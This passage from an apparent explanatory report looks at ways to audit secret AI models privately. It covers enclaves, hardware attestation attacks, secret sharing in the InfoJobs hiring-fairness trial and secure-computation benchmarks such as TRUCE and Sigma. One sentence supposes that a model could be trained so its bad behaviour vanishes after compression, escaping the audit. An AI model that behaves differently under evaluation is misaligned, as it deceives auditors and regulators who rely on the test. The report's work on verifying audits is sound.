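The slowdown matters far more for inference than for the audit, because an audit happens once per model and a regulator can wait overnight for the result. Running inference in an enclave slows every conversation. At the measured speeds, an answer of 200 tokens would take about 109 seconds in the enclave and one second on the GPU. The design also gives each user session a fresh enclave, so nothing from one person's prompts remains for the next. Copying the model into the enclave took up to two minutes, so a real service would need to keep enclaves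 ready with the model already loaded.

The benchmark results show that the system works, but they are too imprecise to rank set-ups with similar scores. With 500 questions, chance can shift an accuracy score by about four percentage points either way, which is enough to explain the differences between the three CPU set-ups. The GPU's 7.5-point lead over the enclave is probably too large to be due to chance. Some of it comes from formatting, because the scoring program could not parse about a tenth of the compressed model's answers. When Schnabl and colleagues excluded those answers, the compressed model's accuracy rose to 57.4%.

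### Audits of a compressed model

The prepare step allows an owner to audit the compressed model and deploy the full one. Users of the full model would then receive a certificate with the compressed model's score. The certificate proves that the enclave derived the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two models behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues tested how much compression matters by running the same benchmarks at 2, 4 and 8 bits, outside the enclave. The 4-bit and 8-bit versions performed very similarly. Among readable answers, their MMLU accuracy was 56.2% and 57.5%, and their summaries were about equally similar to the reference texts. The 2-bit version did worse, mainly because it gave more unreadable answers. Out of 500 replies at each level, 10 were toxic at 2 bits, 12 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits.

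These results make the 4-bit score a reasonable estimate of the model's average performance. They are much weaker evidence about rare failures, which are often the reason for a safety audit. A fault that appears once in 1,000 prompts has a 61% chance of being missed by a test of 500 (0.999^500). Two models can also give the same number of toxic replies but to different prompts, so equal totals don't show that compression left the model's behaviour unchanged. A dishonest owner might also train a model whose bad behaviour disappears after compression.

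The protocol allows the owner to serve the compressed model that the auditor tested, which would solve the problem but make the product somewhat weaker. Alternatively, an enclave with a suitable GPU could run the uncompressed Llama model. Schnabl and colleagues expect that models too large for one GPU will still need the prepare step. They add that the step could also cover further training, but that would weaken the certificate considerably. Unlike rounding the weights, further training is usually meant to change a model's behaviour, so a score from before the training could be irrelevant afterwards.

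### If the hardware fails

Every certificate in this design depends on a signing key staying inside the hardware. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys from current Intel processors and other cryptographic keys from AMD processors, in TEE.fail and related studies.

The processors' attestations also support Nvidia's GPU attestations, and SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that the researchers could break the GPU attestations too. Auditors have begun to use this kind of hardware; the Gemini test combined an Intel processor with an Nvidia GPU.

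Someone with a stolen key can forge certificates. They could publish a passing score for a model that was never tested, or attach a genuine audit result to answers from a different model. They could also use a false attestation to trick a model's owner into sending the weights, or an auditor into sending the test questions, to an ordinary computer.

Forged certificates do less lasting damage than leaked secrets. A regulator that learns of a forgery can withdraw the certificate and repeat the audit on other hardware. The public log would help the regulator find every certificate signed with the stolen key, but not work out which ones were forged. Nobody can take back copied weights, and an auditor whose questions leaked would have to write new ones.

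Both chipmakers replied that they had never promised to prevent such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. After two earlier studies of such attacks, Intel had declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. It said that an extra protection mode on its newer processors could help against one of the two attacks, and that anyone relying on an attestation should check how well the machine is physically protected. Nvidia also excludes physical attacks, according to CCStartup's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025).

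This exclusion may surprise cloud customers because enclaves are meant to protect them from the cloud provider, which has physical access to the hardware, as Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The Cambridge design has the same problem. Schnabl and colleagues claim that isolation and memory encryption keep out physical attackers, which is more than Intel and AMD promise.

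Their own prototype depended on AWS instead. Only AWS can issue a Nitro attestation, and AWS says its operators have no means of accessing customers' machines. But *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, says that Nitro has no memory encryption and would not protect against an AWS insider with physical access. If that is right, the claim about physical attackers does not hold for the prototype, and trusting its certificates means trusting AWS's assurances and data-centre security.

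### Later fixes and checks on a machine's owner

The post also argues that the weakness behind the 2025 attacks will last as long as the affected hardware, because no software update can remove it. AMD's fixes since then address other flaws. In August 2026, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed a flaw that also required physical access. AMD considered it out of scope but had already fixed it in firmware for its server processors dated November and December 2025. The Hacker News reports that AMD issued fixes dated 12 August 2026 for two more flaws, Mior and Skyfall, and planned further firmware for server makers in November and December. In September the same outlet reported a new attack, DDRop, that breaks the protections of both Intel and AMD.

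Some attacks don't require physical access to the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes a 2026 study in which a malicious cloud host could read protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestations. Companies can usually fix such flaws with updates, and users can refuse machines that lack them.

Updates can't fix the physical weakness, so cloud companies and Intel have worked on ways to show who controls a machine. An ordinary attestation proves that a chip is genuine but not where it is, so a processor in an attacker's basement can look the same as one in a guarded data centre. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a public registry where users can look up an Intel processor's identity number and confirm that the processor belongs to Google. Flashbots, which runs enclave services for blockchains,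 has added this check to its software but would prefer a scheme that any hosting company can use.

Intel is developing a signed statement that a particular processor belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) propose it in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, which was still a draft in July 2026. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period, and a company could easily sell a server before its statement expires.

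These checks protect against strangers with stolen keys, but not against the company that controls the machine. In the Gemini test, AVERI would have learned from a registry entry that its questions were going to a computer owned by Google, the company it wanted to hide them from. An auditor could instead use Intel's scheme to refuse any machine that belongs to the model's owner. The remaining risk would be that the hosting company colludes with the model's owner or fails to keep intruders out.

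### Certificates from several vendors

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running every step separately on several vendors' enclaves, so that users can choose which attestation to trust. This makes results harder to fake, because a forger who has broken only one vendor's chips will produce a certificate that conflicts with the others. But a leak from any one of the enclaves would expose the weights and questions.

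Suppose that each of three enclaves has a 5% chance of being broken, independently of the others. If users accept a score only when all three agree, a forger has to break all of them:

0.05³ = 0.0125%

A thief has to break only one:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

With a single enclave, both risks would be 5%. The benefit of using three enclaves is probably smaller than this calculation implies, because the enclaves' risks aren't independent. TEE.fail and DDRop both worked against Intel and AMD, so a single attack could break two of the three enclaves at once.

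Scores for the same model also have to match closely enough that a difference is evidence of a problem. The prototype's three CPU set-ups ran the same compressed model and scored between 48.6% and 52.6% on MMLU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute this spread to random sampling when the model generates text. A forger could therefore add two or three points to a score without being noticed. The audits would need settings that remove this randomness, or an agreed limit on how far scores may differ.

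Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what the audit must keep secret. If the model's weights are public, a leak would expose only the test questions, and if the benchmark is also public, there is nothing to steal. Using several vendors is then clearly better than using one. The owner of a valuable private model has good reason to refuse, since each additional enclave is another place where someone could steal the weights. The Ritual employee's post suggests using secure computation to split secrets among the machines, so that none holds a complete copy, but warns that this is slower and requires much more network traffic.

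## Secure computation on hiring records: the InfoJobs demonstrator

An enclave protects data only as long as its chip resists attack, whereas secure computation needs no special hardware. In its simplest form, each secret is split into pieces that reveal nothing on their own, and the pieces go to different organisations. The organisations then calculate with the pieces. Anyone who holds all the pieces can recover the secret, so the organisations have to keep them apart.

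*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this method at InfoJobs, a Spanish job platform with more than 10 million candidates. The private data here are applicants' personal details, such as gender or ethnicity. An auditor needs them to check whether a hiring system treats groups differently, but many applicants would not want an employer to have them.

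### Additive secret sharing

Suppose three people apply for a job and an auditor wants to know how many are women. A computer codes each woman as 1 and each man as 0, then draws a random number from 0 to 999 for each applicant. The platform receives the code plus the random number, and a third party receives the negative of the random number. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so 1,002 becomes 2 and −417 becomes 583.

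| Applicant | Code | Random number | Platform's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 417 | 418 | 583 |
| Bruno | 0 | 902 | 902 | 98 |
| Carla | 1 | 256 | 257 | 744 |
| Total | 2 | | 577 | 425 |

Each party adds up its own column, and the two then add their totals to get 577 + 425 = 1,002, which wraps around to 2. The platform cannot tell from Ana's share of 418 whether she is a woman with the random number 417 or a man with 418, because both are equally likely, and more computing power would not help. Without the wrap-around, a few shares would reveal whether someone is a woman, since only a woman could have a share of 1,000.

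Now suppose the platform's records show that the employer hired Ana and Bruno. Each party adds its shares for those two only, and the combined total is 1, so one of the two women got the job. This also reveals that Carla, the only rejected applicant, is a woman, because two women applied and only one was hired. Secure computation hides the inputs during the calculation (input privacy), but it doesn't prevent someone from inferring them from the results (output privacy).

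Larger groups reduce this risk, and so does the noise added by differential privacy. He and colleagues prefer to avoid noise because many job offers attract few applicants. They recommend a minimum number of applicants for each result to make the statistics reliable, which would also help protect privacy.

Addition takes little work because each party does it alone. Real data has more than two categories, so the parties also have to test whether a hidden code matches, say, the oldest age group. To count the women in that group, they multiply two hidden results. The test and the multiplication both require them to exchange more masked messages.

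### The independent third party

The system is designed around a conflict in EU law. The AI Act requires providers of hiring systems to keep monitoring them after launch, including for discrimination, but data protection law generally forbids companies from processing data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. He et al. consider explicit consent the only exception likely to apply, but applicants may not feel free to refuse a prospective employer. The AI Act has its own exception for detecting bias, but they read it as covering only the data used to develop and test a system.

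They therefore propose that applicants give their consent, and their data, to an independent third party:

1. The platform sends each applicant to a page that the third party runs, with a pseudonymous number that links the records.
2. The applicant answers the questions or declines. The third party turns an answer into a numerical code and records a refusal as −1.
3. The third party splits the code into two shares, sends one to the platform, keeps the other and deletes the original.
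4. The two organisations later combine their shares with the platform's records of rankings and hiring decisions, and learn only the results for each group.

The third party should ask only after applicants know whether they got the job, so that nobody feels pressure to answer. If the platform received no share for people who declined, it would know who they were, so they are given a code of −1. With wrap-around at 1,000, −1 is the same as 999, and a random number of 640 would give the platform a share of 639, which looks like any other share. During the calculation, the parties test each hidden code for −1 and leave out the matches, without learning which codes matched.

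He and colleagues write that neither party can access the raw data. This is true of the stored shares, but the third party reads every answer before splitting it, so applicants have to trust it to keep no copy. If applicants' own browsers split the answers instead, the third party would never see an answer or know who had declined.

### The InfoJobs run

InfoJobs ran the system on 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, covering January to June 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes on a computing cluster with up to 48 processor cores, or about 640 applications a second. That is fast enough for daily monitoring. He and colleagues do not time the secure computation separately or compare it with an unprotected run, so it is unclear how much time the privacy protection adds.

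The age and gender data was real, volunteered by candidates while using the site. InfoJobs sorted the ages into three bands: under 27, 27 to 37, and over 37. Neither age nor gender is a specially protected category of data, so InfoJobs could use its existing records without asking candidates for anything new.

The third party, however, was simulated. InfoJobs created both sets of shares and stored them as two separate datasets. It already had the original data, so the secret sharing hid nothing from it. The run is good evidence that the calculation works on a real platform's records at this scale. It did not test whether applicants would agree to share more sensitive data, or how much slower the calculation would be if two organisations had to exchange messages over the internet.

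The system calculated four measures under secret sharing, for single groups and for combinations such as women over 37.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Pool diversity | Each group's share of the applicants |
| Group exposure | Each group's share of recruiters' attention, which is greater for higher-ranked applicants |
| Demographic parity | How often each group gets a good outcome, such as an interview |
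| Equal opportunity | How often qualified applicants in each group get a good outcome |

Equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified. The InfoJobs team considered it necessary to use an algorithm's matching scores to decide this because there were too many applications to label by hand. If those scores underrate women, the calculation will leave out many qualified women, and the bias it was meant to detect may make the result look fair.

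In a separate test on invented data, the secure results matched an ordinary calculation to within about a billionth. He and colleagues do not report whether InfoJobs' system treated any group unfairly. They found the measures harder to interpret than to calculate. US regulators have a rule of thumb that a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's, but EU law has no fixed threshold. The system can therefore flag a gap, but a court would have to consider the circumstances before calling it discrimination.

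### Missing answers

With a real third party, the results would depend on how many applicants answered. He and colleagues suggest publishing a margin of error with each result. For a proportion p among n people, the usual 95% margin is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 100 women apply and 20% of them get an interview, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. If only 25 of them state their gender, it rises to about 16 points, which is enough to hide a serious disparity.

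The people who decline may also differ from those who answer. If highly educated applicants answer more often, the auditor can correct for this by giving more weight to the less educated applicants who did answer. Such reweighting is unreliable if members of a minority decline because they belong to it. In that case, the auditor can only report a range of possible results, which may be too wide to be useful.

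A companion survey, *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026), asked 833 job seekers in Europe about their willingness to take part. When asked directly, respondents ranked privacy protections among the most important features of such a system. When they chose between complete hypothetical systems, the fairness goal and payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than commercial companies, which favours a research centre as the third party. Actual participation may be lower than the survey suggests, because agreeing in a survey is easier than disclosing one's ethnicity after a rejection.

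### Collusion

The design assumes that the platform and the third party do not collude. If they did, they could recover every applicant's answers by adding pairs of shares, without anyone else noticing. A hacker who broke into both organisations could do the same. He and colleagues argue that independent organisations with different interests are unlikely to collude. That is plausible for a university or a charity, but less so for a company that depends on the platform for income. Splitting each answer among three organisations would be safer, because all three would have to collude, but it would require more coordination.

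FINDHR, the EU-funded research project behind the system, describes its published code as secure two-party computation. The code builds on MPyC, an open-source library that is documented as secure only against semi-honest adversaries that control less than half of the parties. With two parties, a single semi-honest party is already half, so the library's stated guarantee does not apply. He and colleagues do not explain how their implementation deals with this. It made no difference in the trial because InfoJobs held all the data anyway, but a real deployment would have to address the problem.

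### False records

The design also assumes that both parties are semi-honest. A platform that did not follow the protocol could change the result without knowing any applicant's gender. In the example above, it could add 1 to its total of 577, and the combined result would show three women instead of two. Protocols designed to withstand malicious parties can detect such changes by attaching a secret check value to each share.

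They would not detect false hiring records, because the platform supplies those itself. It could enter rankings from a fairer model, or replace its real interview decisions with random ones. Random decisions would produce similar interview rates for every large group, so the platform would look fair even without knowing who belonged to which group.

But applicants know whether they got an interview, so the third party could ask them on the same page and compare their answers with the platform's records. This would show whether the platform had falsified many outcomes, but not whether it had falsified rankings, which applicants never see.

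### Why the calculation was cheap

InfoJobs ran its hiring model as usual, outside the secure computation, and supplied only the model's outputs and recruiters' decisions. For each application, the secure computation had to compare a few hidden codes and add up the results, which takes far fewer operations on hidden values than running a neural network would.

InfoJobs' records, like the logs from LinkedIn and Dailymotion, show how the live system treated people, but an auditor can't use them to test how the model would rank the same CV under a different name. If fewer women get jobs, the cause could be the model, the recruiters or both. Group exposure comes closer to isolating the model because it depends on the ranking.

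### The Boston wage study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council has used secret sharing for much longer, to measure pay gaps. The council is a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, who were reluctant to share their payroll data. It has worked with Boston University since 2015.

Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts* explains the method. Each employer adds huge random numbers to its pay totals for groups such as men and women. It sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party adds up the random numbers and sends the university only the sum, which the university subtracts from the combined masked totals to get the region's true totals. Because employers mask their own figures, neither organisation sees an individual employer's totals, whereas in the InfoJobs design the third party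 sees each answer first.

Between 40 and 70 employers took part in the first two runs, in 2015 and 2016. The 2016 report covered more than 112,000 employees and found that women earned 77 cents for every dollar men earned, according to the City of Boston's *First-of-its-kind report on Greater Boston gender wage gap released*. The Boston Women's Workforce Council's *2023 Annual Report* (2023) covered 103 employers and 165,475 employees, and found that women earned 79 cents. Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 88 cents by 2025, when 101 employers and 125,000 employees took part.

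Some of the recent improvement may come from changes in who took part. The number of employees fell by about a quarter between 2023 and 2025, while the number of employers hardly changed, so some large employers may have left. The council warned in 2023 that rounds can be compared only broadly because participation changes.

The council publishes figures for an industry only if at least eight employers in it take part. With only two, each could subtract its own figures from the total to find the other's. The council also removes individual employees from the analysis if including them might reveal who they are.

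An employer could enter false figures here too, but it has little reason to, because the published results do not identify it. That also means the study can't hold any single employer to account. A hiring platform under audit has a much stronger motive to lie, since the result is about its own system. The Boston study shows that secret sharing can get reluctant organisations to contribute data year after year, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work against an organisation with something to hide.

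In 2024 Massachusetts passed a law requiring employers with 100 or more employees to report pay data, and later chose Boston University to build the platform. Because reporting is compulsory, the results should depend less on who volunteers. The state's first report under the law, published in May 2025, covered the make-up of the workforce, and the pay reports were still in preparation.

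## One evaluation run three ways: what secure computation costs on a neural network

InfoJobs ran its hiring model normally and used secure computation only to count the results. To test a secret model with secret questions, an auditor has to run the model itself under secure computation, which is far slower. In 2024 Microsoft Research measured the difference by running the same evaluations on a trusted third party's machine, in an enclave and under secure computation.

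### Multiplying two hidden numbers

A neural network mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. Two parties can add shared numbers as easily as in the InfoJobs count, but multiplication is harder. If x = x₁ + x₂ and y = y₁ + y₂, the product includes x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, and neither party can calculate these terms alone because each holds only one factor of each.

The usual solution relies on random numbers prepared beforehand. In the system Microsoft used, which Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues (2024) describe in *Sigma*, a trusted dealer prepares these numbers. Suppose the hidden numbers are a weight of 6 and an input of 7, and the arithmetic again wraps around at 1,000. The dealer draws two random numbers, r = 20 and s = 30, multiplies them to get 600, and splits all three values into shares.

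| Value | Owner's share | Auditor's share | Total after wrap-around |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight x | 250 | 756 | 6 |
| Input y | 903 | 104 | 7 |
| r | 312 | 708 | 20 |
| s | 455 | 575 | 30 |
| r × s | 130 | 470 | 600 |

Each party adds its shares of x and r and sends the sum to the other. The owner sends 562 and the auditor sends 464, so both learn that x + r = 26. They do the same for y and s and learn that y + s = 37. Neither party knows r or s, so 26 and 37 tell them nothing about the weight or the input. The product they want is

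x × y = 26 × 37 − 26 × s − 37 × r + r × s

Each party can work out its part of this from its own shares, and the owner also adds the public term, 26 × 37 = 962:

Owner: 962 − 26 × 455 − 37 × 312 + 130 = −22,282, which wraps around to 718

Auditor: −26 × 575 − 37 × 708 + 470 = −40,676, which wraps around to 324

The two results add up to 1,042, which wraps around to 42. In a real network, the parties would carry 718 and 324 into the next step as shares of a hidden 42, without adding them up.

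Every hidden value needs its own random mask. If the parties masked two weights with the same mask r, the difference between the masked values would reveal the difference between the weights. They can still mask whole tables of numbers at once, so all the multiplications in one layer of the network need only one exchange of messages.

### Rounding, softmax and GELU

These protocols work with whole numbers, so the parties might store 1.25 as 125 and 2.00 as 200. The product, 25,000, stands for 2.5000, which has four digits after the decimal point instead of two, and the parties have to remove the extra digits without seeing the number. Each could shorten its own share, but Gupta and colleagues note that recent research has found this insecure. Sigma uses a protocol that rounds exactly but takes more computing resources.

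Language models also use functions that are not made of additions and multiplications. Softmax turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1:

softmax(xᵢ) = e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + … + e^xₙ)

Softmax requires exponentials and a division, and in practice the parties also have to find the largest score. GELU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, turns large negative numbers into values close to zero, and follows a curve in between. An ordinary program would check which case applies, but here neither party knows the number.

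Sigma solves this with function secret sharing, in which the dealer splits a function, instead of a number, into one key per party. Each party applies its key to the same masked number and obtains a share of the function's value. The parties exchange less data than with older methods, but they do more computing and need very large keys. The function can be a look-up table. To calculate GELU on 50-bit numbers, an earlier system needed a table with 2^50 entries, whereas Sigma needs one with 2^8, or 256.

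A language model normally spends most of its running time on matrix multiplication. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026), a review of 62 systems, explains that other operations take most of the time under secure computation. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) found that softmax, GELU, rounding and similar operations took 56% of the running time when Sigma, a secure-computation system, ran the small language model BERT-base.

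### The TRUCE measurements

Rajore and colleagues built TRUCE, Microsoft's platform for private benchmarks, and tested it with public models and datasets. To test the trusted third party, they loaded the model and the questions onto one machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud with an Nvidia H100 GPU. To test the enclave, they switched the GPU to its confidential mode. To test secure computation, they ran Sigma on two such machines, one for each party, joined by a 24 Gbit/s link. They averaged the language models' running times over ten samples of 100 tokens each.

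In the four tests, BERT-Base classified short texts as positive or negative, Airavata, a Hindi language model, predicted whether one sentence followed from another, Llama2-7B predicted the last word of a passage, and VGG16 classified photographs. The last column of the table gives the total traffic divided by the number of samples.

| Model and dataset | Samples | Third party, seconds per sample | Enclave, seconds per sample | Secure computation, seconds per sample | Traffic per sample under secure computation |
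|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, SST2 | 1,821 | 0.00137 | 0.00161 | 1.322 | 0.79 GB |
| Airavata, IndicXNLI | 5,010 | 0.00832 | 0.00845 | 12.157 | 15.1 GB |
| Llama2-7B, LAMBADA | 5,153 | 0.05298 | 0.05354 | 12.269 | 38.6 GB |
| VGG16, ImageNet-1k | 10,000 | 0.00055 | 0.00058 | 0.329 | 0.32 GB |

For Llama2-7B, the enclave added about 1% to the running time, while secure computation made it about 230 times as long:

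0.05354 / 0.05298 ≈ 1.01

12.269 / 0.05298 ≈ 232

This is the smallest slowdown of the four. The others were about 600 times for VGG16, 960 times for BERT-Base and 1,460 times for Airavata. Airavata and Llama2-7B took almost the same time under secure computation, but Airavata's ordinary run was six times as fast, so the slowdown depends as much on the speed of the ordinary run as on the cryptography.

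The network seems to explain most of the delay for Llama2-7B. There are 8 bits in a byte, so sending 38.6 GB over the link takes

38.6 × 8 / 24 ≈ 12.9 seconds

That is slightly more than the measured 12.3 seconds, so the traffic and time figures can't describe exactly the same thing. The traffic total may count both directions, which a link can carry at once, or the real test passages may have been longer than the timed samples. By the same calculation, data transfer accounts for only 20% of the measured time for BERT-Base, 32% for VGG16 and 41% for Airavata. A faster link would therefore help, but probably not in proportion to its speed.

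The 12.3 seconds probably also exclude the dealer's work. Das and colleagues classify Sigma's published times as covering only the phase after the dealer delivers the keys. Each query needs new keys, which they put at 255 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model. Sending that much over TRUCE's link would take another 85 seconds.

The dealer also weakens the security claim. Rajore and colleagues describe secure computation as not requiring the parties to trust anyone, but Sigma's dealer knows every mask and could uncover one party's secrets by colluding with the other. Gupta and colleagues mention that the two parties can instead generate the random numbers together, which removes the dealer but means more work for both.

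LAMBADA, the test used on Llama2-7B, suits this method because it requires only a one-word answer. Full written answers, like those from Gemini that AVERI's staff judged, would take longer because a language model runs once for every token it writes. At 12.3 seconds per token, a 200-token answer would take about 41 minutes, although a system that reuses earlier calculations can produce later tokens faster.

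### Measured overhead of confidential GPUs

The Gemini team estimated, without measuring, that its enclave slowed the work by less than 5%. TRUCE's measurements support that figure for a large language model but not for a small one, BERT-Base, which took 17% longer in the enclave. The enclave added only 0.24 milliseconds per sample for BERT-Base and 0.56 for Llama2-7B. Some of the added time is the same however much work the GPU does, so it makes up a larger share of the total when the model is fast.

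In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025) found that confidential mode reduced the number of tokens an H100 could process per second by 4–8%, and that the loss shrank with longer inputs and larger batches. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested Nvidia's newer B200 GPUs on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. They measured a loss of 1–3% with well-configured software but 30–40% with some standard set-ups.

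This gap comes mainly from how the processor sends instructions to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction travels through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer, so a program that sends 181 separate instructions per token incurs that delay 181 times. In a synthetic test of that kind, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the whole step and sent it as a single instruction, the slowdown fell to 4%.

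They also tested a 229-billion-parameter model spread over several GPUs with encrypted links. The loss was about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. This is encouraging for audits of models too large for one chip, although the test covered only a single machine and left out attestation and start-up time. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in low figures, but they report the bad configurations in as much detail as the good ones.

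### Secure computation in 2025 and 2026

Secure computation on language models has become somewhat faster since TRUCE, but it has not reached much larger models. *Puma* (2023) was the first system to run a 7-billion-parameter model this way, at about five minutes per token. In 2024, Sigma ran a 13-billion-parameter model in 38 seconds. As of July 2026, the only larger model Das and colleagues had found running under full protection had 16.4 billion parameters, and it uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. Another system encrypted only part of the computation and ran a model with 70 billion parameters, while leading commercial models have more than a trillion.

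The table shows the most relevant recent results for models of this size.

| System | Model | Time for one pass | Hardware | Security assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BumbleBee (2025) | LLaMA-7B | 832 seconds | CPUs | Two semi-honest parties, no dealer |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-7B | 8.9 seconds | Two Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs | Two semi-honest parties and a trusted dealer |
| FuseFSS (2026) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 10.6 seconds | Same | Same |

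The FuseFSS times are much shorter than the 23 seconds that Gupta and colleagues first reported for Llama2-7B, mostly because Ma and colleagues used newer hardware and a short input of 64 tokens. When they ran Sigma on the same machines, it took 10.9 seconds on LLaMA-7B, so FuseFSS was 1.22 times as fast. By default, their set-up treats the model's weights as public and hides only the user's input. A confidential audit must hide the weights too, which could take longer.

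Secure computation also takes longer when the parties are farther apart. Ma and colleagues measured 1.1 seconds for BERT-base on their own machines, but they estimate 3.4 seconds over a local network and 9.9 seconds over a slower one. The time for an auditor and an owner in different cities would be closer to 9.9 seconds, or longer.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets an owner compute on encrypted questions without decrypting them, needs neither the dealer nor the constant exchange of messages. A 2025 system called NEXUS takes 52 seconds per token on four A100 GPUs when it processes 32 queries together. Das and colleagues estimate about 28 minutes for a single query. Batching suits an audit better than it suits a conversation, because the auditor has all the questions at the start.

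For a 70-billion-parameter model, Das and colleagues project between two minutes and several hours per token, depending on the method. Sigma would be at the fast end, but its keys for one query would take about 1.4 terabytes. These figures are extrapolations from much smaller models. Ranking the systems is also difficult because the published tests differ so much in model, hardware and security assumptions. Of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems in the review, only one allowed a direct comparison.

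### What the three-way test leaves open

Secure computation hides the weights but not the architecture. Both parties have to carry out the same sequence of operations, so both know how many layers the model has and how large they are. An owner whose design is a trade secret would have to reveal it or use an enclave, which can hide the architecture as well as the weights.

Sigma assumes that both parties are semi-honest, as do the InfoJobs design and 55 of the 62 systems in the review. A party that altered its share could therefore falsify the result. Only four of the systems protect against malicious parties. One of them, Mosformer (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025), runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as leading semi-honest systems once the preparation is complete. This suggests that protecting against cheating need not slow a system much, but these models are far smaller than Llama2-7B.

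Even with that protection, the owner can enter a model other than the one its customers use. The auditor can cheat in a similar way, by showing a regulator good questions and then testing the model on bad ones. Rajore and colleagues propose that the auditor commit to every question in advance. A second auditor then picks 100 at random and inspects them. If fewer than 95% of the questions are sound, the chance that all 100 pass is at most

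0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

The test's owner would still have to prove that it used the committed questions in the evaluation. TRUCE describes this step, but the experiment did not include it. The model's owner would need a similar proof for the weights.

The owner also has to cooperate throughout. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to check AI services, notes that every cryptographic method of this kind requires the provider to run the protocol.

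### Receipts for later audits

Lycklama, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *Holding Secrets Accountable*, connect an audit to the model that customers actually used. Their system, Arc, is for audits that take place after something has gone wrong. For example, a customer whose bank has refused a loan may want to know whether the bank's model would have treated a similar applicant differently. Arc works in three stages:

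1. During training, the owners of the data commit to it. The machines that train the model commit to the result, and the parties sign these commitments.
2. When a customer uses the model, the owner has to show that it matches the commitment. The customer receives the answer and a receipt, which contains commitments to the training data, the model, the question and the answer.
3. In an audit, the customer presents the receipt and the owners enter the model and the data again. The auditing machines check everything against the receipt, then run the audit under secure computation. If an owner enters something else or breaks off the audit, the protocol identifies the culprit.

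Arc is designed to withstand malicious parties, but each secure computation needs at least one honest machine, and the faster protocols need an honest majority.

The difficult part is checking hidden weights against a commitment. An enclave can simply hash the weights it receives, but in secure computation no machine sees them, and calculating a hash from shares is very slow. Arc uses the weights as the coefficients of a polynomial instead. If the weights are 3, 5 and 2, the polynomial is

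g(B) = 3B + 5B² + 2B³

The owner commits to this polynomial and enters shares of the weights. The parties draw a random value for B only after both steps. If B is 4, they use the shares to calculate g(4) = 12 + 80 + 128 = 220. This takes little computation because B is public, so each party only has to multiply its own shares by known numbers and add them up. The owner then proves that the committed polynomial also gives 220. If it had entered shares of 3, 5 and 1, the result from the shares would have been 156. Two different polynomials can agree at a few values of B, but drawing B from a very large range makes this extremely unlikely. The parties also add a random mask to the result, since 220 would otherwise reveal something about the weights.

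Lycklama and colleagues tested Arc on four models, the largest a version of BERT with 85 million parameters. Training that model on 2,500 examples under semi-honest secure computation took 5.4 days over a local network. Arc's checks added 11 minutes, whereas checks based on hashing would have added 1.1 days. When a model answered a question, Arc's checks took at least ten times as long as computing the answer, though only seconds for the small models and a few minutes for BERT. A customer's receipt is 720 bytes regardless of the model's size.

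Llama2-7B has about 80 times as many parameters as that version of BERT. If the time grows in proportion, checking its weights would take hours. That might be acceptable in an audit, because the machines can keep the checked shares and reuse them for every question.

Giving receipts to a chatbot's users would be much harder. Arc can issue a receipt only if the provider answers under secure computation or attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the answer. Secure computation takes 12 seconds per token, which is far too slow for conversation, so a provider that wants to run its model at normal speed has to generate the proofs.

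## Zero-knowledge proofs of audits: ZkAudit and the systems that followed

Under secure computation, the owner and the auditor run the model together on masked values, which makes it hundreds of times slower. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner runs the model alone at normal speed and then produces a file showing that the result is correct. Anyone can check the file later, without special hardware or the owner's help. Producing the file takes far more computing than running the model, so for years researchers could do it only for very simple models. ZkAudit, published in 2024, reported the first results for whole audits of deep neural networks.

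### What a proof guarantees

The statement to be proved has a public part and a hidden part. In an audit, the public part might be the test questions, a score of 84% and a commitment to the weights. The hidden part is the weights and every intermediate number the model calculates. The owner has to prove that the committed weights produce that score on those questions.

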